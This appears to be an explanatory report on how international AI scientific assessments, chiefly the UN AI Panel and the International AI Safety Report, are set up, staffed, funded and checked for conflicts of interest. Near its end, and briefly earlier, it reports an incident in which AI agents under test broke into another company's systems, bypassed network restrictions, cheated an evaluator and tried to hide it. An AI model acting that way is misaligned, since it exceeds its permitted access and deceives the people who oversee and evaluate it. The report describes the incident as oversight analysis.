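# How International Scientific Assessments of AI Are Produced, Reviewed and Checked

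## What a scientific assessment is and who assesses AI

A scientific assessment is an organised expert judgement of existing research, made to inform decisions. The experts read published research, decide how much to trust it, and tell governments where researchers agree and disagree. They run no new experiments. Climate change has had an assessment body since 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and biodiversity has had one since 2012. Artificial intelligence has two assessment efforts. The UK government commissions the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

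Few ministers can judge a machine-learning paper for themselves, so it matters who picks an assessment's authors, what evidence they accept, who may object to a draft, and whether anyone checks its predictions years later.

One finding can appear in several kinds of document. The research organisation METR gives software tasks to AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal, using tools) and sorts the tasks by how long a human programmer needs for them. METR's papers are original research because they report new measurements. A literature review would summarise those papers alongside others on the same question, and a small team typically writes it on its own initiative for fellow researchers. By contrast, governments asked the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for its judgement, and 40 people from 37 countries had to reach broad agreement on it. In its preliminary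 report, the panel (2026) told governments that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and described what would follow if that rate held.

Policy advice goes further and recommends what a government should do. The UN has received such advice on AI from the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that finished in 2024 with a report proposing, among other things, a scientific panel. The UN's *FAQ* on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the earlier group as policy-oriented and the new one as scientific.

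The line between assessment and original research is less strict than the definition suggests. When governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2015, there was little literature to assess. The IPCC called on researchers to write the missing studies before a cut-off date and then assessed them, according to Livingston's *Reports*, a chapter on how the IPCC produces its documents. In a milder case from AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute for the second full AI Safety Report, because they wanted more specific scenarios and forecasts than those in the first edition.

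### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

All of these bodies follow some version of the IPCC's rule that assessments should be "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive" (IPCC, 2024). Authors may present climate projections and discuss what different responses would lead to, but they may not tell policymakers which response to choose. For example, an author can write that a certain cut in emissions would keep warming below a certain level, but governments decide whether to make the cut. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the UN Panel, uses almost the same wording, and the AI Safety Report likewise makes no specific policy recommendations.

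The rule has proved awkward to apply. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* follows one chart through three rounds of IPCC reports. Authors drew the "burning embers" diagram for the 2001 report, using blurred bands of colour to show the temperature rise at which different kinds of harm would begin. They meant to supply the facts and leave governments to decide what counted as dangerous. A US government reviewer objected that even implying there was enough evidence for such a decision came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the chart far too cautious. In the next round, a US reviewer again called the chapter prescriptive, and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with 2°C as a policy target. In 2014 the UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the latest version to make it look neutral. Mahony concludes that nobody can permanently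 fix the line between relevance and prescription, and that scientists and officials redraw it each time.

That seems right, but the rule does keep outright instructions to governments out of the text. It does much less to limit emphasis. In their first report, for example, the UN Panel's members call platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describe a UN-based platform as one promising option. That is close to a recommendation, and the UN itself set up the Panel.

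### Four bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC. Its members are 195 governments, and hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, in three working groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. The physical-science report grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Seventh Assessment Report* says the team for the current one has 193 authors and review editors from 62 countries. The gap between completed sets of reports has grown from five years to nine. According to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page, the present cycle should end with a synthesis by late 2029, but governments still cannot agree when the three main reports will appear. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December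 2026 that they had agreed the next year's budget but postponed the timetable again.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) took the IPCC as its model. It has nearly 150 member states, though the United States has decided to leave. The EU publicly regretted that decision at the February 2026 plenary (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Most IPBES assessments cover a single theme. The first that IPBES called "fast-track", on business and biodiversity, still took 79 experts three years, according to Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary*.

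The idea of copying the IPCC for AI surfaced in 2023. In July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. They foresaw two difficulties: there was little research on advanced AI to assess, and the commission would have to resist politicisation. In October, Suleyman (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for an International Panel on AI Safety. They wanted computer scientists to run it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". This would have been a departure from the IPCC, where government representatives take the major decisions and elect the scientists who guide its work.

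At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. An interim report followed in May 2024, the first full AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute to it. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel.

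The UN Panel has the wider remit, which covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks but excludes military uses. It first met on 3 March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report. In that time its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report came out on 1 July. The next annual report will go to a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Between annual reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on one pressing issue. It announced the first on 21 September 2026, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

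| Body | Size | Report cycle | Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 member governments; 193 authors and review editors on one current report | Full set every five to nine years | Member governments |
| IPBES | Nearly 150 member governments; 79 experts on a recent report | Reports on separate themes; second global assessment due in 2028 | Member governments |
| AI Safety Report | Over 30 writers; over 100 experts in all | About once a year | UK government, after the Bletchley summit |
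| UN Panel | 40 members | Once a year, plus thematic briefs | UN General Assembly |

The two AI bodies share more people and ideas than the table shows. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also served as senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. Both groups base their argument on an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until acting may be too late, and the UN Panel cites the AI Safety Report for this idea. Readers should therefore not treat agreement between the two as two independent findings.

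### Credible, relevant and legitimate

An assessment can be correct and still change nothing. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and a later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that expert knowledge needs credibility, salience and legitimacy to influence anyone. Knowledge is credible if the audience thinks the science meets the standards of the field. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time for that choice. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the process was fair and took the audience's interests into account.

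Each audience judges all three for itself, so the same report can satisfy the US Congress but not farmers in Zimbabwe. Most users cannot check the science, so they tend to judge credibility by who took part and which organisation was behind the report.

Cash and colleagues add that each quality has a minimum, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a forerunner of the IPBES reports, fell short on relevance. It covered questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC was weak on legitimacy, and participants from developing countries began asking why so few of the scientists and perspectives came from their part of the world.

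Improving an assessment in one respect can weaken it in another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Widening participation makes the process seem fairer to the new participants, but it can also change the framing so much that the report no longer addresses the concerns of the people who first wanted it.

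The UN Panel's membership shows this tension. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality, which gives many countries some stake in the result. But the United States and China hold only four seats between them, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel may lose less first-hand knowledge than this suggests, because members of other nationalities may work in those countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility fragile and warns that institutions that fail to keep it lose their authority.

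But these qualities don't always conflict. Wider participation can bring in evidence that a narrower group would not have known to look for. The UN Panel's preliminary report includes a case from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A team from a few rich countries might well have missed this error.

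Cash and colleagues drew the test from studies of water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, all of which change more slowly than AI. They do not say where the minimums lie, and they acknowledge that these differ between issues and shift over time. The test is therefore better at explaining why an assessment failed than at predicting which one will. It is still useful for comparing designs, because anyone applying it has to consider what a reform would make worse as well as what it would improve.

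### From commission to later checking

An assessment has seven stages. Someone commissions it, and someone appoints the experts. The experts decide which evidence to include, then draft the text. Reviewers comment, governments may approve the result, and someone can later check it against events.

The IPCC's assessment process is the longest. Governments first approve an outline in plenary, which is thought to make them more likely to accept the final text. The selected authors then assess mainly peer-reviewed literature. Experts review the first full draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Governments then review the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials will read, once more before agreeing on it line by line with the authors present.

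The AI Safety Report goes through fewer stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil-society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel comment on a combined draft. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and governments do not vote on the text. The UN Panel's 40 members agreed on the preliminary report among themselves, with wider consultation of outside experts to follow. The UN has no power to review or approve their findings.

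The seventh stage, comparing predictions with later outcomes, is missing from Livingston's account of IPCC production, which stops at approval, and from the steps listed by both AI bodies. Cash and colleagues thought it matters because credibility changes over time, as users eventually get to ask whether the scientists were right.

### Scenario, projection, forecast

Whether a statement about the future can be checked later depends on what kind of statement it is. A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could unfold, usually without a probability attached. Bengio and colleagues give three scenarios for AI up to 2030, all of which they call plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at current rates, or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. These scenarios are a sensible planning aid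 because a government can ask how its policies would fare under each. But together they cover nearly everything that could happen, so almost no outcome by 2030 could prove them wrong.

A projection states what would follow if certain assumptions held. For example, the UN Panel projects that if progress keeps up its recent pace, agents will "soon" (no date is given) manage software jobs that take a human programmer days or weeks. The assumed pace matters a great deal. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, compared with a little over threefold and about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months. If the trend breaks, the projection has not failed, because its condition no longer holds.

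A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. The UN Panel's sources for its economic findings include an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Like every forecast, it depends on the forecaster's assumptions, and the Panel notes that economic forecasts for AI diverge widely because their assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work differ. Because the estimate gives a maximum and a period, economists will be able to check it by the mid-2030s, provided they can separate the effect of AI on productivity from other effects.

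## Who commissions, appoints and hosts the experts

Well before drafting begins, governments decide what the experts may write about, how to choose them, which office will organise their work and when the arrangement comes up for renewal. The UN's member states spent seven months of 2025 arguing over these points for the UN Panel. The UK government published a short set of rules for the AI Safety Report three months after the Bletchley summit.

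### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution creates the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society.

Clause 1 requires the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one summary report a year, with thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The 40 members serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", so they represent neither a government nor an employer. They elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", so governments can comment but cannot instruct the Panel.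 The United Nations held one such informal briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Panel's preliminary report came out.

Under clause 2, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The UN General Assembly did not specify who checks these disclosures or what would disqualify someone.

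Under clause 3, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments and take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

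The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. After the 2027 meeting, governments are supposed to have agreed on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, so the scientists' work feeds directly into a political negotiation in which they have no formal role. The Secretary-General has to provide the Panel's staff within existing resources, and the Assembly encourages donors to contribute.

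The Assembly used the preamble to limit the resolution and all work by the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, however much research there is on them.

The last clause gives governments their strongest control over the Panel, because it lets the Assembly decide during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so that decision could come roughly halfway through them.

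The resolution contains no rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides how to prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and apply such rules themselves, which is a demanding task for people who mostly meet online and have little experience of the UN.

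### What the negotiators dropped

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out a fairly simple initial design, in which a selection committee would oversee open nominations of independent experts.

The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a structure much closer to the IPCC's. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states to steer the work, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. The bloc "strongly" rejected the selection committee, which its own structure would have made unnecessary.

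The first full draft, issued on 19 March, satisfied neither business nor campaign groups. Under it, the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to choose the research areas and oversee all the reports. The Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. Its members would "contribute" to the experts' work, but nobody had defined how. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group that reproduced the draft with comments, liked the Expert Committee's small size and asked for scientists from companies to be eligible. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), campaign groups complained that the relationship between the two committees was unclear and wanted firmer safeguards against capture by companies or states.

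In May the facilitators dropped the second committee and instead proposed a "Plenary on AI" for governments. CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, summarizes the proposal in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Plenary would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. It would also elect half of a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. The committee would pick the 40 experts.

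Both bodies disappeared within three weeks. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could offer administrative guidance, while Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* left selection to the Secretary-General, who would submit a "closed list" to the Assembly. It also encouraged candidates to disclose their interests but no longer required them to. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation, had welcomed the May changes and considered this draft a step backwards (*Final Stretch, High Stakes*, 2025).

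Later drafts restored some of the safeguards. By late June, the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* had made disclosure compulsory again and limited each country to two members. The fourth revision, in July, capped members per affiliation instead of per nationality and dropped the preference for candidates nominated by governments. The final resolution includes both caps and restores the preference for government nominees.

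| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | How governments would follow the work |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Selection committee | Reports to the Global Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General for 20 experts; Assembly for 40 advisers | Reports to the Global Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | Committee of 20, half of it elected by governments | Plenary on AI, twice a year |
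| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list; Assembly appoints | One Assembly session a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | Secretary-General proposes a list; Assembly appoints | Up to two Assembly sessions a year |

Governments gave up collective control over the Panel, but each kept the right to put forward candidates. This left much of the power over membership with the Secretary-General. Governments had also meant to limit the involvement of the rest of the UN. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and shrinking donations, and says member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The March draft had named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and that office as sources of staff, but the final text mentions only an inter-agency working group.

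According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes people from ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but it can give "substantive support" if the Panel asks for it. That support may well matter, because the Panel's 40 experts work part-time and on a tight deadline.

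### The 40 members and the vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the digital office, ITU and UNESCO carried out an independent review of the candidates. The resulting list had 19 women and 21 men.

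The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's experts on 12 February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States had asked for a recorded vote on what should have been a formality. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

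The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she also said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

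The US objection about ceding authority is weak if taken literally, because the Panel has no authority over AI. It cannot set rules or even recommend policies, and two of its members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American academics. A more charitable reading is that the US was worried the Panel would lead to common rules. A shared scientific account makes such rules easier to negotiate, and the Assembly resolution that created the Panel also set up a forum for discussing governance. A government that wants no common rules therefore has a reason to oppose the Panel, even though the Panel avoids prescribing anything.

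Lovelace's complaint about transparency has more merit. The UN published the selection criteria and named the three reviewing offices, but the Panel's FAQ does not explain how they narrowed 2,600 names to 40. An appointment committee like the one proposed in May would at least have made a known group of people answerable for the choice.

Another weakness was that the Assembly voted on the 40 members as a single list, so a government that objected to one member could only accept the whole list, reject it or abstain. Ukraine abstained, and its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank.

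Several of the Panel's supporters used the meeting to say what they wanted the Panel to do. China asked it to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The UK urged members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote, although developing countries had lost the argument over a plenary.

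### The AI Safety Report: one government and one chair

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned the AI Safety Report and chose Bengio to lead it. Its rules for the first edition, the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The secretariat handles recruitment, meetings and comments, and advises the chair on making the report useful to policymakers.

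Other governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed nominees from the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Their backgrounds vary widely. China nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. More than half of the 31 people named worked for a government or an intergovernmental body. Nominees also agree to promote the findings at home, which in theory gives the report an advocate in each country. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

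Accounts of who set the rules differ slightly. The UK set them unilaterally, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page says the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the rules. Both could be true if the UK drafted the rules and the panel later endorsed them. Either way, countries outside the Bletchley group had no say. Pouget and colleagues note that the few dozen governments involved were mostly those of high-income countries.

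The arrangement was fast and gave the writers a knowledgeable host. The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models. Pouget and colleagues consider this a significant advantage that would be hard to copy within the UN. But the arrangement also makes the report depend on one government's continued goodwill. When the first full edition appeared, the UK had promised to provide the secretariat only until governments agreed on a long-term international home. For the 2026 edition, a year later, the UK had again commissioned the report and the same institute still housed the secretariat, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

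### How close should governments be?

Governments have much more control over the IPCC, where they elect the bureau and approve each report's outline. The authors still decide what the evidence shows, but they answer questions that governments have already agreed on.

The argument for keeping governments further away is that it protects an assessment's credibility. Officials who choose the questions and the leadership can avoid embarrassing topics and block people they dislike. Getting nearly 200 governments to agree also takes a long time, and Oweke says the politicisation of climate change has made approval harder at the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues accept that involving policymakers can dilute findings, particularly when experts have to judge how likely future outcomes are.

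Even so, they wanted the UN to copy the IPCC. They think the process of reaching agreement is valuable in itself, because the officials who take part also work on national policy and in other international negotiations. A scientifically excellent report can still have nobody in government who feels responsible for it. Oweke makes a similar point, warning that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. He represented the side that lost this argument at the UN, though he does not ask to reopen it. He thinks the Panel can earn political support by being open about its procedures, showing that its decisions are independent and including diverse perspectives.

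A group of mostly Western researchers and the main bloc of developing countries, unlikely allies, both wanted governments included in the UN process, but the governments of the Global North prevented this.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise during the negotiations. An advisory council of states could amend the experts' report and approve it, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. This would stop a single government from blocking a report, which is a risk when everyone must agree. But two-thirds of the council could still change a finding that the scientists considered correct, and the outvoted governments might feel no more bound by the result than if they had not taken part.

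There is some evidence that a report can do without formal government backing. Pouget and colleagues themselves cite the Stern Review, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and published in 2006. Other governments did not negotiate its text, yet the UN drew on it widely. But one famous success is weak evidence, because people tend to forget the reports that failed. Giving governments a seat also doesn't guarantee that they will stay. The United States has decided to leave IPBES, even though every member helps to approve its reports. A plenary probably wouldn't have won US support for the UN Panel either, because the US complained about the influence of authoritarian governments, which would have had seats.

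Government involvement seems easier to defend at the start of an assessment than at the end, because scientists can still give unwelcome answers to the questions governments say matter to them. Even in the independent report that Pouget and colleagues propose, policymakers might endorse the list of questions but would not change the text. The UN Panel can consult governments only through its sessions with the Assembly. It could use one to discuss the next report's outline without any change to the resolution, and it would still be free to ignore their views.

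### Two reports or one

Pouget and colleagues doubt that any single body could do everything governments want from an assessment of AI. Including more countries makes the work slower, and covering the topics each country cares about makes it less coherent. Insisting on peer-reviewed research rules out much of the latest information, which companies hold. They therefore propose two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. A separate international body would publish a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, under the editorial control of independent academics.

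The second report would need a permanent host, and they found no ideal candidate. The emerging network of national AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge, but its members came from a small group of friendly and mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had long produced annual expert reports, but it had a reputation as a club of rich nations, and China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did best on independence and global reach, but its funding tends to come project by project, which could make the report precarious.

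Pouget and colleagues also considered but rejected a lighter model for the UN, that of the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which reports directly to the General Assembly. Governments supply the committee with data, commission its reports and review its drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions, neither of which is true of AI.

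The UN's Panel is closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC, but governments have even less of a role in it, since they neither commission individual reports nor review drafts. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN. They feared that it would weaken the treatment of AI's risks without winning the political support that the UN is good at providing. They added, however, that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

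There are now two reports, but not the two they had in mind. Independent experts write both about once a year, and governments do not approve either. No body yet does the slow work of getting governments to agree on findings about AI. The reports complement each other mainly in scope, since the UN Panel has the wider remit. This division is useful and partly addresses ICC's concern that a UN panel would duplicate or contradict existing scientific bodies.

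Coordinating the two reports is harder. Pouget and colleagues recommended that they share some experts and staff, and they do share Bengio, who heads both. But Pouget and colleagues also warned the UN against relying too heavily on the independent AI Safety Report for its analysis of advanced AI, because governments that had no part in that report might then reject the UN's version as well. Most UN members were not at the Bletchley summit, and the UN Panel already cites the AI Safety Report for the central dilemma in its argument.

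## Funding, company ties and conflicts of interest

Governments cannot change the wording of either AI report, but they and others can still influence its authors by paying for the work or employing them. Authors have a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from an assessment's conclusions. Having one is not misconduct, and most people in that position probably try hard to be fair, but outsiders cannot tell whether they succeed.

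### How money and employment can bias an assessment

Bias is more likely to enter an assessment through choices that readers can't see than through outright falsehoods, which would be hard to get past 40 experts. These choices include which topics get a chapter and whether a risk "could" or "will" grow. Suppose a panel is writing about AI in hospitals, and one member works for a company that sells it to them. That member will probably know more about the trials in which the company's tools did well than the ones in which they failed. The member may also favour the company without being asked, because they expect to be back at work next week with colleagues who will have read the chapter, and they may own shares.

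Donors can affect the whole assessment body. A government that pays for this year's report can decline to pay for the next one, and the staff who raise the money know that. This could keep anyone from proposing a paragraph that the government would dislike, and such an omission is very hard to detect afterwards.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Members list their jobs, grants, shares and other interests so that colleagues, and sometimes the public, can take these into account. This discourages people from hiding a tie that a journalist might find, but it doesn't remove the tie. Readers also have no good way to judge how much less to trust a finding because one of its 40 authors works for Google.

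Recusal means that a member with a conflict stays out of the discussion and drafting on that subject. It works well when the interest is narrow. A drug regulator's adviser who has taken money from one manufacturer can sit out the decision on that manufacturer's drug and take part in the others. Recusal is much harder to apply to an annual report on AI, because almost every finding affects Google or Microsoft in some way. It would suit the UN Panel's thematic briefs better, since each covers one issue and may concern one company.

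A body can also accept that its authors have interests and build balanced teams, so that people with different interests correct each other. Employees of two rival companies may well challenge each other's claims about whose model is better. They are less likely to disagree about whether governments should regulate both companies, so the team also needs people with no stake in the industry.

Pooled funding reduces pressure from donors. Donors pay into a common fund, and the body spends it without tying anyone's money to a particular report, so a donor can't fund only the topics it likes. But a donor that supplies most of the fund can still threaten to withdraw.

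### Who pays for the UN Panel

Before the July meeting in Geneva, a South African journalist asked Guterres how the UN could support the Panel within existing resources, according to a UN transcript. The journalist said that there were no resources and that the UN itself was talking about running out of money that same month. Guterres replied that the Panel's purpose was of global interest and that there would be many ways to pay for it.

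The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, made financial and in-kind contributions to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the Panel's preliminary report, the secretariat thanks them and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The acknowledgement does not give the amounts, so readers cannot tell from it whether a donor paid for one meeting room or for most of the staff, which would be much more worrying.

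The report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Gill, work in the UN's digital office, and two of those nine handle fundraising and logistics. Another nine are rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, help with editing and drafting, so they have more opportunity than most to affect the text. They answer to the Panel on content and language and to the university on administrative matters, but they have to follow the secretariat's timelines and share what they produce.

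That is a sensible rule for drafters. If an official asked them to soften a sentence, they would have good grounds to refer the request to the Panel. The rule does less to address the interests of the digital office, which has its own policy work and raises money for the Panel. Because UN bodies compete for donations, the office has a reason to want reports that donors like, even if its staff never edit a draft.

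The members are "experts on mission", a UN legal status for people who work for the organisation without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations also cover their conduct and accountability. The promise is useful, especially for members whose governments might pressure them, but it covers only instructions, and employees can usually tell what their employer would dislike without being told.

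### Members with company posts

Governments disagreed about their own role in the Panel, but Oweke recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that there was wide agreement that the experts should be independent of big technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, and Oweke thinks this tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. Governments hoped the Panel would help correct this imbalance.

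Even so, Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology firm, and adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the four: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

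Counting only ties to large American companies understates members' links to industry, because the biographies of at least seven other members mention a company that they founded, run or work for. For example, Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before moving to a research laboratory. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, so he has a stake in a line of research, though not in a commercial product.

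Members can also have ties to states. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member Ukraine had reservations about, chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

These ties mattered more from September 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed a named company in a thematic brief. The brief, summarised on the Panel's page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers agents that bypassed network restrictions at OpenAI, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in it. A recusal rule would have had to specify whether Panel members from those companies could work on the brief.

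It isn't obvious which way their interests pointed. OpenAI's competitors might gain if it looked careless, while Microsoft might lose. But all these companies might prefer governments to see such incidents as a difficult research problem rather than as negligence.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the Panel of encouraging that view. They argue that OpenAI's system did what its builders had set it up to do, because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way of reaching it and weakly enforced rules. They say the Panel wrote mainly about misaligned agents when it should have written about failures of oversight and the company's liability. They do not claim that members with company jobs caused this.

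The charge is partly unfair. The Panel did write that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discussed civil liability, including how hard it can be to prove causation or define reasonable care. The remaining dispute is about emphasis, which is where a conflict of interest would be most likely to show. But emphasis can also have innocent explanations. Researchers who have spent years on misalignment, for example, will naturally look for it, whoever employs them.

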